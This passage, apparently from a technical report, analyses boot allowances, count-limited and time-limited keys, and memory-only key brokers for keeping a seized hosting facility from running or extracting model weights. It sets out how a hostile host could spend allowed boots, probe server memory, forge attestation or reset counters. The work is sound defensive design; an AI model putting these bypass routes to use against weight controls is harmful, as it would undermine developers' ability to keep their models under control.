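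The idea dates to 2006, when Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues proposed, in *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects*, decryption keys that a TPM would use at most a given number of times. They suggested that a copyright owner could put many encrypted films on someone's computer and limit how many that person could watch. They compared the problem to offline payments, where a customer can copy an old account balance and spend it again, and a shop without a connection can't tell. They said this can't be prevented offline without a trusted component in the customer's device. A seized broker is in the same position as that device, except that its holder would be reusing boots rather than money. Count-limited keys required new functions that the TPMs of the time didn't have.

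Some commercial hardware can now limit how many operations a key performs. Thales' *Object Usage Count* explains how to set this limit for a key in the company's hardware security modules, which return an error once the limit is reached. A developer could put the wrapping key in such a module, so that each boot used up one decryption of k. The module's Crypto Officer, an administrator role, sets the limit. Before relying on it, a developer should find out whether the same login can later raise the limit or restore the key from a backup with an old count, because a host may get that login. Nobody appears to have announced a boot allowance for model weights.

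The allowance depends on how long an outage the developer wants to cover. At the rate from Meta's training run, about 7.8 of 2,048 servers reboot each day, so a 14-day outage uses

14 × 7.76 ≈ 109 boots

on average. About half of such outages would use more than the average, and a developer that wanted to cover 99% of them would need about 134.

The host gets the same allowance. If the whole building loses power after the cut, the host can start 109 servers, or about 5% of the fleet, which is enough for 13 copies of a model that needs eight servers per copy. If the power stays on, the host can use the 109 boots to replace servers as they fail, which keeps the fleet at full strength for about 14 days. After that, the fleet shrinks as it would under per-boot release. After 180 days, 53% of the servers would still be running the model, compared with 51% without the allowance.

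These figures are reassuring to a developer worried about large-scale use, but less so if the host needs only one server. Each boot lasts 264 days on average, so a host that used 109 boots one after another could keep a single server running for about 79 years, which is longer than the hardware would last.

The same limit applies to an honest facility. If a storm cuts both the power and the foreign links, the operators can restart only 5% of their servers. To let them restart everything, the developer would have to allow at least 2,048 boots, and a host could then restart everything once. The developer can choose the size of the allowance, but every boot it allows for surviving an outage is also available to a host it wants to shut out.

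A broker needs only 109 boots because the servers share them, so it can give them to whichever servers fail. The developer could instead seal k to each machine with an allowance of one boot. This would cover nearly all failures during a 14-day outage, since about three servers would need a second boot, but it would allow up to 2,048 boots in total.

A boot allowance is harder to manage with several brokers. If three brokers each have their own counter and an allowance of 109 boots, the host gets 327 boots, enough for 16% of the fleet. The developer can divide the 109 among them instead, but if a broker breaks down, its unused boots are lost. A replacement broker must not start with a full allowance, and the host must not be able to reset a counter.

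The limit holds only if the approved program does not pass k or the decrypted weights to another server. The program also must not seal k, because a single release would then give that machine permanent access to k.

Counting boots does much less to stop a host that wants to read the weights. The host can switch off a server, attach equipment to its memory and reload the model on it up to 109 times, which strict per-boot release would prevent. With a forged attestation report, the host would need only one boot.

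Time-limited keys apply the same idea to hours. A key that works for 72 hours after its last renewal can cover an outage of up to 72 hours, but it also lets a host keep using the key for that long without renewing it. This limit holds only if the enclave has a clock that the host can't slow down. The proposed Weight Custody Manifest works this way, but the Agentic AI Foundation's article leaves the choice of a suitable time source to whoever deploys the system.

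### Brokers with no way to recover

A developer can also choose a broker that keeps k only in memory, with no sealed copy, recovery key or quorum to restore it. This broker allows single restarts during an outage, but after a full power loss nobody in the building can boot the model until the developer sends k again.

C8s already treats its brokers' signing key like this. Asad and colleagues point out that a new version of the broker has a new measurement, so the operator has to attest it again. A facility that kept its weight key this way would need k from the developer after every broker update.

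Since a host can keep a broker running on a small generator, the developer may want a tighter limit, which it can set by forbidding brokers to pass k to one another. At Meta's rate, three such brokers would all fail during a 14-day outage only about once in 7,000 outages, as long as the power stayed on. A host that seized the building could expect the last of them to survive for

264 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 484 days

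With a single broker, the host's average falls to 264 days, but an honest facility would lose its broker in about 5% of 14-day outages.

A memory-only broker also suits a boot allowance because it doesn't need a hardware counter. The count and k are in the same enclave's memory, so a restart erases both, and restoring an old file from disk wouldn't give the host more boots. The host would have to replay the enclave's old memory while the broker was running. Asad and colleagues rely on the hardware to detect that, though they exclude physical attacks. If the developer lets one broker pass k to another, the first must divide its remaining boots with the second instead of copying the count. After a full power loss, the host would have no boots left instead of 109, even if its operator were honest.
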